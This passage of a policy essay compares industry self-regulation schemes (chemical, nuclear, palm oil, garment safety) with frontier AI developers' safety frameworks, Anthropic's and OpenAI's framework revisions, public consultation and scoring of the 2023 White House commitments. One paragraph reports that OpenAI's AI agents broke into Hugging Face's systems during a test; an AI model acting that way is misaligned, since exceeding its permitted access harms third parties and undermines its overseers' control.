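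The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) credits the programme with safer operations. PIRG's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' facilities since 1990. These figures cannot settle the American debate over the programme because neither includes a comparison with similar companies outside it. King and Lenox's results show how much that comparison can change the conclusion.

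### Codes as clubs

Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), give a general account of why some codes change behaviour and others do not. They treat a code as what economists call a club, a group whose members share a benefit that they can keep from outsiders. The benefit is a good reputation with customers, regulators and neighbours.

Without a club, companies are tempted to free-ride, enjoying a shared benefit while others pay for it. Suppose an industry has 100 equal firms, and each can spend 10 on safety, which improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 20 across all firms. If every firm spends the money, each receives 20. But each firm gets back only 20/100, or 0.2, from its own spending, so it does better by letting the others pay. A firm that made up 60% of the industry would get back 12 and would spend the money whatever the others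 did. King and Lenox make a similar point about Du Pont, which had so much to lose from the industry's bad name that joining made sense even if others did nothing.

A members-only brand gives smaller firms a reason to join, because they cannot get its benefits otherwise. However, it also gives them a reason to shirk once they have joined, because the public sees the brand and not the work behind it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses free riding by non-members, shirking by members, and adverse selection, in which the worst firms are the most eager to join because they have the most to hide. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a study for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems as a weakness of Responsible Care.

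Prakash and Potoski call a club's enforcement its "sword" and grade it by strength. A weak sword is outside audits alone. A medium sword adds publication of the results, so that customers and campaigners can react to them. A strong sword adds penalties from the club's sponsor for members who fail. On this scale, Responsible Care had no sword before 2005 and a weak one afterwards.

Codes with weak swords have a mixed record. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. Outside auditors certify that facilities meet it, usually without publishing what they find. Li and colleagues cite two studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Michael Toffel, in which certified facilities improved their environmental performance. One possible reason for the contrast with Responsible Care is that companies that volunteer for ISO 14001 audits may already be willing to change, whereas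 Responsible Care's members had to accept auditors or leave their trade association.

The theory is less helpful about who should write the rules. A club can have a respected brand and strict enforcement even if its standard protects members from the harms that concern them and ignores everyone else. Prakash and Potoski distinguish demanding standards from lenient ones, but a club gains from a demanding standard only if the people who reward it can tell which kind it has.

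### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but every company with a reactor could see that another accident at any plant might end the industry. Within the year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because of this shared risk.

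About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team, which includes experienced people from other nuclear companies, watches operators at work, interviews staff and examines maintenance, so it sees a good deal that a company could keep out of a written report. The plant's managers must then say how they will fix the problems the team found. INPO grades plants from 1, the best, to 5. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how the plants compare, and those whose plants have done badly have to face the people best able to understand why.

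A bad grade can also cost a company money, because the companies' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. The ultimate threat is closure by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

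Embarrassment was not always enough to make a company change its leaders. According to Rees, INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years and got little response. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had slept on duty in the control room and closed the plant, which stopped the owner from selling the plant's electricity. The company's chairman and president left only after this closure and a harsh INPO assessment of senior management that followed it.

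The public has almost no part in INPO's system. INPO and its members write the standards, and the plant reports and grades are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports on safety incidents from a public interest group. Supporters of the secrecy argue that staff are more candid about mistakes when the mistakes will not be made public. By Prakash and Potoski's definition, INPO does not have a "strong sword" because it does not publish its findings. Its experience suggests that publication matters less when those who can punish a company, in this case its insurer and its regulator, already have the information or can get it.

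Rees thought INPO had been highly successful. American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Through interviews, he also traced particular improvements at plants to INPO's criticism, which is better evidence than the trend alone. But every American nuclear company joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Shutdowns may also have fallen because the NRC wrote stricter rules and stationed more inspectors at plants in the same years, and because companies sell more electricity when they avoid shutdowns. INPO probably deserves a substantial part of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

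INPO's inspectors did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had unusual advantages. It had few companies, and regulation limited competition among them, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a cheaper rival. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure on members, impartial checks, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. INPO has all three, though its forum does not include the public.

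### Schemes that give critics a seat

In a multi-stakeholder initiative, companies, civil society organisations and sometimes governments set and run a standard together. One example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. If participation were enough to make a code work, these schemes should be among the most effective.

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, studied such schemes for about ten years. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) assessed 40 international initiatives on subjects from palm oil to online privacy. It examined who governed them, how demanding their standards were, how they looked for abuses, and what victims could do about abuse. It concluded that the initiatives had helped companies and campaigners learn from one another but had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or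 getting victims a remedy.

Campaign groups had seats, but very few schemes gave any to the people most at risk, such as farm workers or villagers living beside a mine. Many schemes relied on companies' own reports, or on short audits that could easily miss forced labour or harassment. The researchers found little evidence that the schemes made affected people safer.

Defenders of multi-stakeholder schemes reply that they never meant the schemes to replace laws and courts. They argue that a scheme should be compared with having no scheme at all, often in a country whose government does not enforce its own labour law. They also say that bringing hostile parties together has value in itself, and that a general verdict on 40 schemes is unfair to the better ones. The point about comparison is a good one, because MSI Integrity's researchers mostly judged how the schemes were designed and what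 others had written about their effects, and did not measure conditions with and without them.

Where researchers have made that comparison, the results are sometimes better. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil includes growers, manufacturers, banks and environmental groups. Auditors certify its plantations, and it can suspend members. In 2016 it suspended the Malaysian company IOI, which promptly lost large customers. Kimberly Carlson and colleagues, in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (2018), estimated that certification cut the yearly rate of forest loss on plantations by a third, from 9.8% to 6.6%. Companies had partly kept their promise, but the researchers also found that most certified plantations had little forest left when they joined, so the scheme saved an area that was small relative to the problem.

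MSI Integrity's researchers preferred agreements that the people affected can enforce. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions and clothing brands then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which gave the two sides equal votes. Independent engineers inspected factories and published their findings. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. Factories later repaired most of the hazards found in the first inspections.

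### Consultation and enforcement side by side

The table sorts these cases and several from the professions by how widely the authors consulted and how strongly somebody enforced the result.

| | Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad consultation** | Bangladesh Accord: most hazards repaired. Palm oil roundtable: a third less forest loss on certified plantations. General Medical Council: effect on patients' safety hard to isolate. | Computing society's ethics code: no effect on survey answers. Many of MSI Integrity's 40 schemes: little evidence of benefit. |
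| **Narrow consultation** | INPO: far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group. | Responsible Care before 2005: no cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents. Protein designers' commitments: no outcomes measured yet. |

Some of these placements are debatable. Responsible Care had hundreds of local panels, but it is in the bottom row because the industry wrote the codes and controlled the national panel's agenda. After 2005 it belongs somewhere between the columns, because it had real auditors but they had little to enforce. Critics of the palm oil roundtable would say it suspends members too rarely to count as strict.

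The results are generally better on the left, and the difference between the rows is much less obvious. Suppose, to simplify, that three strongly enforced codes succeeded and three weakly enforced ones failed. If enforcement made no difference, six cases would fall into this pattern by chance only one time in 20. That would be fairly strong evidence if the six were a random sample, but scholars write books about institutions that seem to have worked, and nobody has listed every code that an industry adopted and forgot.

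The cases in the left column also have legal backing in common. A regulator with legal powers stood behind INPO, the GMC has such powers itself, and the Accord's signatories had agreed to a binding contract. Industries may accept strict enforcement only when a disaster or a threatened law has already pushed them to change, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without the enforcement.

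The computing society's code is enough to show that open consultation does not reliably change what people do. If Rees is even roughly right about INPO, a code can also make people safer when the public did not help write it. But these cases cannot show that consultation adds nothing, because no two codes with the same enforcement differed only in who wrote them. They also cannot show whether INPO's standards are as strict as the people living near reactors would have chosen.

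Some evidence about enforcement comes from a randomised trial. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Laura Boudreau worked with foreign clothing retailers that wanted their suppliers in Bangladesh to obey a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. She randomly chose which of 84 factories the retailers would press to comply. Those factories followed the law more closely and became slightly safer than the others. Running the same kind of trial on consultation would be much harder, because an industry usually has only one code.

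## How frontier AI developers write and revise their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer can loosen its safety framework whenever its own leaders agree, whereas a trade association that wants to loosen its code has to persuade its member firms. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still decide most of what goes into it. Outsiders judging a framework therefore need to know who can rewrite it as well as what it promises today.

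### From first draft to revision

Anthropic describes its procedure in unusual detail. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes. It does not have to publish a draft, so critics may first see a rule on the day it begins to apply.

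Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer largely decide how dangerous a model is. Every three to six months, the company's specialists write a Risk Report on its models. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

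At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision, and a safety committee of the board oversees it. Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

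OpenAI had to apply the higher threshold in August 2026. Its staff could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little or no human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. But it made the first judgement about Astra's capabilities alone, using its own tests.

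Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its staff test whether a model is approaching one of the framework's "critical capability levels". If it is, internal councils review the plan for dealing with it.

At all three companies, people who are responsible for the business also decide whether a model needs safeguards that will cost it money. The Law Society had a similar conflict when it represented and regulated solicitors. Anthropic's Trust comes closest to a separate regulator because its members do not profit from a release, but Anthropic only has to consult it about changes to the policy.

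### What the companies disclose about outside input

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to explain how, if at all, they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and checking whether they follow those frameworks. Because of the words "if at all", a company can keep this promise without consulting anyone, as long as it says so. It would break the promise by saying nothing, even if it had consulted widely.

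| | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025, posts from 2026) | Google DeepMind (versions of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who influence the framework's text | Long-Term Benefit Trust; no others disclosed | "External experts", unnamed | Experts in industry, academia and government, unnamed |
| Outsiders who help to assess a model | Usually some "trusted external parties", unnamed; formal reviewers in certain cases | Government agencies and independent testers, in certain cases | Government institutes and private testing firms, for some models |
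| Who checks that the company follows the framework | A third party, about once a year, on procedure only | A board committee; no outside check disclosed in the framework | An internal council |

All three companies have explained, at least in outline, how outsiders help to test models. They explain much less about who helps to decide whether the framework itself is good enough. OpenAI says it drew on "insights from external experts" but not who the experts were, what they objected to or whether it changed anything as a result. The General Medical Council, by contrast, published the number of replies to its draft and its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main objections. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether the public has any part in the process, such as commenting on drafts, so on this point they have only partly kept the Seoul promise.

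The companies may have consulted people whom these documents do not mention. In the first version of its policy in 2023, Anthropic thanked the non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models, for help with its evaluations. Other advisers may have preferred to stay anonymous. But the Seoul promise was meant to spare outsiders from guessing who was consulted.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

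In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who governs the process. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

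The twelve frameworks' total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores may be natural in a young field. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

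The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination scored 75%. Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive whose job is to manage risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who were not involved in a decision check how it was made. Other dangerous industries use these arrangements to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

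Many of the promises were also too vague for outsiders to identify and report a breach. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it was prepared to accept.

Some companies have weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Outsiders find these changes hard to judge, because a company may drop a rule after learning that it does no good, or because the rule has become inconvenient. A log of changes with reasons helps readers tell these cases apart, though not always by much. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The reason Anthropic gave in its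 log was that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. The reason may well be sound, but Anthropic published it together with the change, when critics could no longer influence the decision.

Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company may take many precautions despite having a poor document, or ignore a good one. They also caution that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Some of the same researchers had helped devise the scheme that the criteria come from, so a company could lose points for having a different idea of good practice. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can hold a company to than of how safe the company is.

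### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, which had scored highest in the assessment, rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* two months later. Until then, it had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. For example, it could deploy a model under the earlier policy only if the model was well short of the danger thresholds or had the safeguards its capabilities required. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed the general promise.

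| | Before February 2026 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | It promises to delay highly capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| If a rival is less careful | It could lower its own safeguards to match | Stronger future safeguards are mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
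| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public account of risk | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on the overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that was clearly better and no more expensive.

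Anthropic's old rule for stopping training had an exception, although Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described it as a binary trigger. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That could easily happen in a competitive industry, so the pledge was already conditional, but many readers thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

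Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, some of the safeguards it would need later might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

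These reasons rested on a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced the company to stop, its staff were under pressure to conclude that the model had not.

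A change to one threshold shows why outsiders might worry about that pressure. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a detailed argument that it had dealt with the risks. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that its newest model did not cross this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing looks bad, but work on the rewrite had begun about a year earlier, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

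### Was the revision an improvement?

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and stop, which it believed would make the world less safe. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option because a company should not make promises it will not keep.

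They also argued that a pause would have given the public a believable warning of serious danger, because pausing would have hurt Anthropic. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would attract much less attention. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without publishing reports like its new ones. Anthropic also set its own safety goals, judged its own progress and decided what to leave out of its public reports. Finally, they argued that if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

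The new starting point may matter more than the lost pledge. If two developers promise to match each other's safeguards and both start with strong ones, neither has a reason to weaken them, but if both start with weak ones, neither has promised to move first. As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy started from strong future safeguards that Anthropic could relax, while the new one starts lower and adds safeguards if rivals do or if Anthropic is well ahead. If every company copied the new policy, they could all end up waiting for one another. But if one rival is determined to proceed with weak safeguards, both policies lead to the same result, since the old one also let Anthropic match that rival. The case for the change therefore depends heavily on whether such a rival exists. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

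Anthropic's revision of its safety framework made the company more likely to keep its promises, mainly because it promised less, but this also weakened the case that keeping them would be enough. The effect on Anthropic's standing to make decisions about risk is less obvious. The company was more honest about its limits, but it also decided, on behalf of everyone exposed to the risk, that other companies' carelessness could justify more risk from its own models.

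Anthropic did not hold an open consultation on the rewrite. It showed previews to some people and collected private comments, but its announcement did not identify these people or explain what their comments had changed. The rewrite took about a year, so there was time for a comment period of several weeks. Publishing a draft for comment probably would not have saved the pledge, because no comment could have made Anthropic's rivals more careful. But it might have led Anthropic to add some of the modest commitments that Williams and Freund suggested afterwards, such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models.

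Readers did change the policy after publication. Some found the new threshold for automated AI research ambiguous, because AI that "doubles the rate of progress" could mean two different things. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI itself and not the productivity of researchers. Its current text gives an example. If developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods in a year, their effective resources grow by 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one:

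9 × 9 = 81 times

Later that month Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The policy otherwise requires a review only in extreme circumstances, when it might be too late to prevent much. A model must have crossed the threshold for automated research, meaning that it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that progress has doubled, probably because of AI. Anthropic must also have cut so much from the public report that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

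The July version, however, may reduce the number of employees who see Anthropic's complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had been sharing them with all staff who had ordinary security clearance, but it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It gave the reasonable explanation that some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing. But employees are among the few people who could notice if a public report was misleading.

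### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic published a new text and then had to show that it would follow it, whereas OpenAI's revision followed an incident. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said that the incident was not the only reason and that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely written in 2023.

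OpenAI changed its practices quickly, pausing some training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers should write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described these as early guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

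OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These demanding precautions suggest that the April 2025 framework no longer describes everything OpenAI does.

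As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework, which makes it hard to hold the company to its new practices. In the November post, for example, OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether a model is safe enough. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outsider could not tell from the published framework which account was right.

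Because of the delay, OpenAI could still publish a draft and invite comments, an opportunity that Anthropic passed up. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept part of the argument for doing so. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The company argued that society should decide where to set those limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

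OpenAI also suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that companies could not easily compare their figures, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' results but calculated them on internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. If society is to set the limit, it will also need a measurement that can be checked independently.

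InfoCom also reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any safety incident. Anthropic had earlier dropped its pledge to pause, so a company can evidently pause without a written pledge. But without one, it can resume whenever it likes, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it resumed too soon.

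### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

AI companies have experience consulting the public about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model checks its own answers against. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

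The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, which shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. They then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic did not sell that model, but it later added a principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution of its commercial models.

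In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages, left others for later, and rejected some proposals with an explanation. It also published the data. The consultation was real in that it changed the text, although OpenAI chose the questions and made every decision. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. It is unclear how much the earlier answers influenced this version.

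These exercises went further than the ones Lara Groves and colleagues had found shortly before. For *Going public* (2023), they interviewed twelve people who worked in commercial AI laboratories or were experts on participation. Interviewees generally thought involving the public would help make AI good for society. But participation was expensive, its supporters were scattered around their companies, and nobody had much reason to publish what they had done. Some worried about exploiting the participants. Staff also found it hard to know whom to ask about a general-purpose system, since almost anyone might use it. As a result, the laboratories consulted people piecemeal, gave them no power over decisions and changed little in response.

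Participants still have no decision-making power. But the later exercises show that a large developer can afford to survey a thousand people, so cost is no longer a convincing excuse for skipping consultation.

### Why risk thresholds received less

One reason is that public views on a chatbot's behaviour help a company make its product. When people rank the chatbot's answers, the company can use the rankings to train a model its customers will like. Views on risk thresholds have no such use, and acting on them could be very expensive. If most people said that a company should wait whenever its tests cannot rule out that its model could help with biological weapons, the company would have to delay a release or explain in public why it was ignoring them.

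The public can say how cautious thresholds should be, even though companies can fairly say that setting them requires technical knowledge and some secrecy. For example, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a paper in 1988 on how much risk from nuclear power stations people should have to tolerate. It invited comments and revised the paper in 1992. The paper set the highest tolerable risk of death for someone living near a large industrial plant at 1 in 10,000 a year.

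Setting a numerical limit on risk would be harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear power. Engineers had methods for estimating the chance of a reactor accident, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a new model will help to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason to be careful with numbers, but the companies are still choosing how much risk to accept. A threshold such as "significantly help a novice to make a weapon" describes what a model can do. It doesn't state how likely a disaster is or how much risk the company has decided to accept, so the public cannot comment sensibly on that choice.

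Some of the most important choices don't require numbers. Anthropic's revision depended on whether a careful company should accept more risk because a careless rival is going ahead. Specialists can help predict what the rival will do and how much a pause would cost. But during the year Anthropic spent on the rewrite, the public could have been asked, in a survey like the ones about chatbot behaviour, whether it would accept the extra risk.

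## Who drafted the joint AI pledges and whether companies kept them

Unlike a single company's safety framework, a joint pledge needs the agreement of every company that signs it, and usually of a government that wants to announce it. Four such pledges appeared between 2023 and 2026, and outsiders had very different amounts of influence over each.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Canada's generative AI code, 2023 | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
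|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | Officials and seven companies | A federal ministry | Thirteen independent experts | Company leaders, with some help from officials |
| Who else had a say | Twenty governments | Invited groups and people who sent comments | About 1,000 stakeholders | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Time taken | At most 11 weeks | Under two months | Over nine months | Five days |
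| Precision | Three pages, mostly general | Specific measures, few definitions | Detailed procedures and deadlines | About 300 words |
| Legal backing | None | None | The EU's AI Act | None |

### Two quick texts from 2023

On May 4, 2023, the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. Eleven weeks later, the Biden administration announced commitments it had negotiated with those four companies and three others. Officials had consulted twenty foreign governments but did not publish a draft or invite comments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

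The companies made eight commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made sound and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

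The July version of the pledges covered only models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4, so a company could sign and then release a slightly weaker model that the pledges didn't cover. In September the White House changed the pledges to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model, so they applied to more companies.

Canada's government moved even faster but consulted more people. In August 2023 the federal industry ministry circulated a short draft code for generative AI, held round tables with invited companies, academics and civil society groups, and took written comments. It published the final code on September 27 with the same six headings as the draft, including safety, fairness and human oversight. The code distinguished companies that develop a system from those that only manage one, and set more commitments for systems open to the public. These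 included outside audits before release, three years before the White House accord included them.

The first signatories were mostly Canadian, among them the AI developer Cohere and the telecoms company Telus. The head of Shopify, one of Canada's largest technology companies, refused to support the code and said the country needed builders more than referees. The government meant the code to fill the gap until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill died in January 2025. The American companies had likewise promised to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress has passed no such law. Stopgaps written quickly can last much longer than planned, which weakens the excuse that there was no time to consult anyone.

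### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the American commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled disagreements. The study counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

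For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for this, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

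| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure is inflated because companies that produced no audio or images got the points automatically. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%, still the best result. The bottom figure has two values because Wang and colleagues give Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. With either value, protecting model weights scored lowest, and at least ten companies had shown no evidence of doing it. Red-teaming, the promise most closely related to the worst dangers, also scored poorly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every type of risk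 on the list.

The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's existing practices fitted the text better. That would be unsurprising, since the first group had negotiated the text. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, took the top six places. The forum's published guidance on carrying out such commitments may have helped, but its members are also rich and publish a great deal, which could explain their high scores too.

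A low score may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it did not disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to reveal how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company disclosed something relevant for each of the three security indicators, so the others could have disclosed more.

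A high score may also be too generous, because companies earned points by publishing suitable documents, which outsiders often could not verify. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, whether or not it was powerful enough for the July 2023 text to cover it.

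The scoring involved a good deal of judgement. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each had awarded points at random to 53% of the combinations, they would still have agreed about half the time:

0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.50

Their agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. If two careful readers with the same rubric often disagree about whether a company kept a promise, the company can claim that it did.

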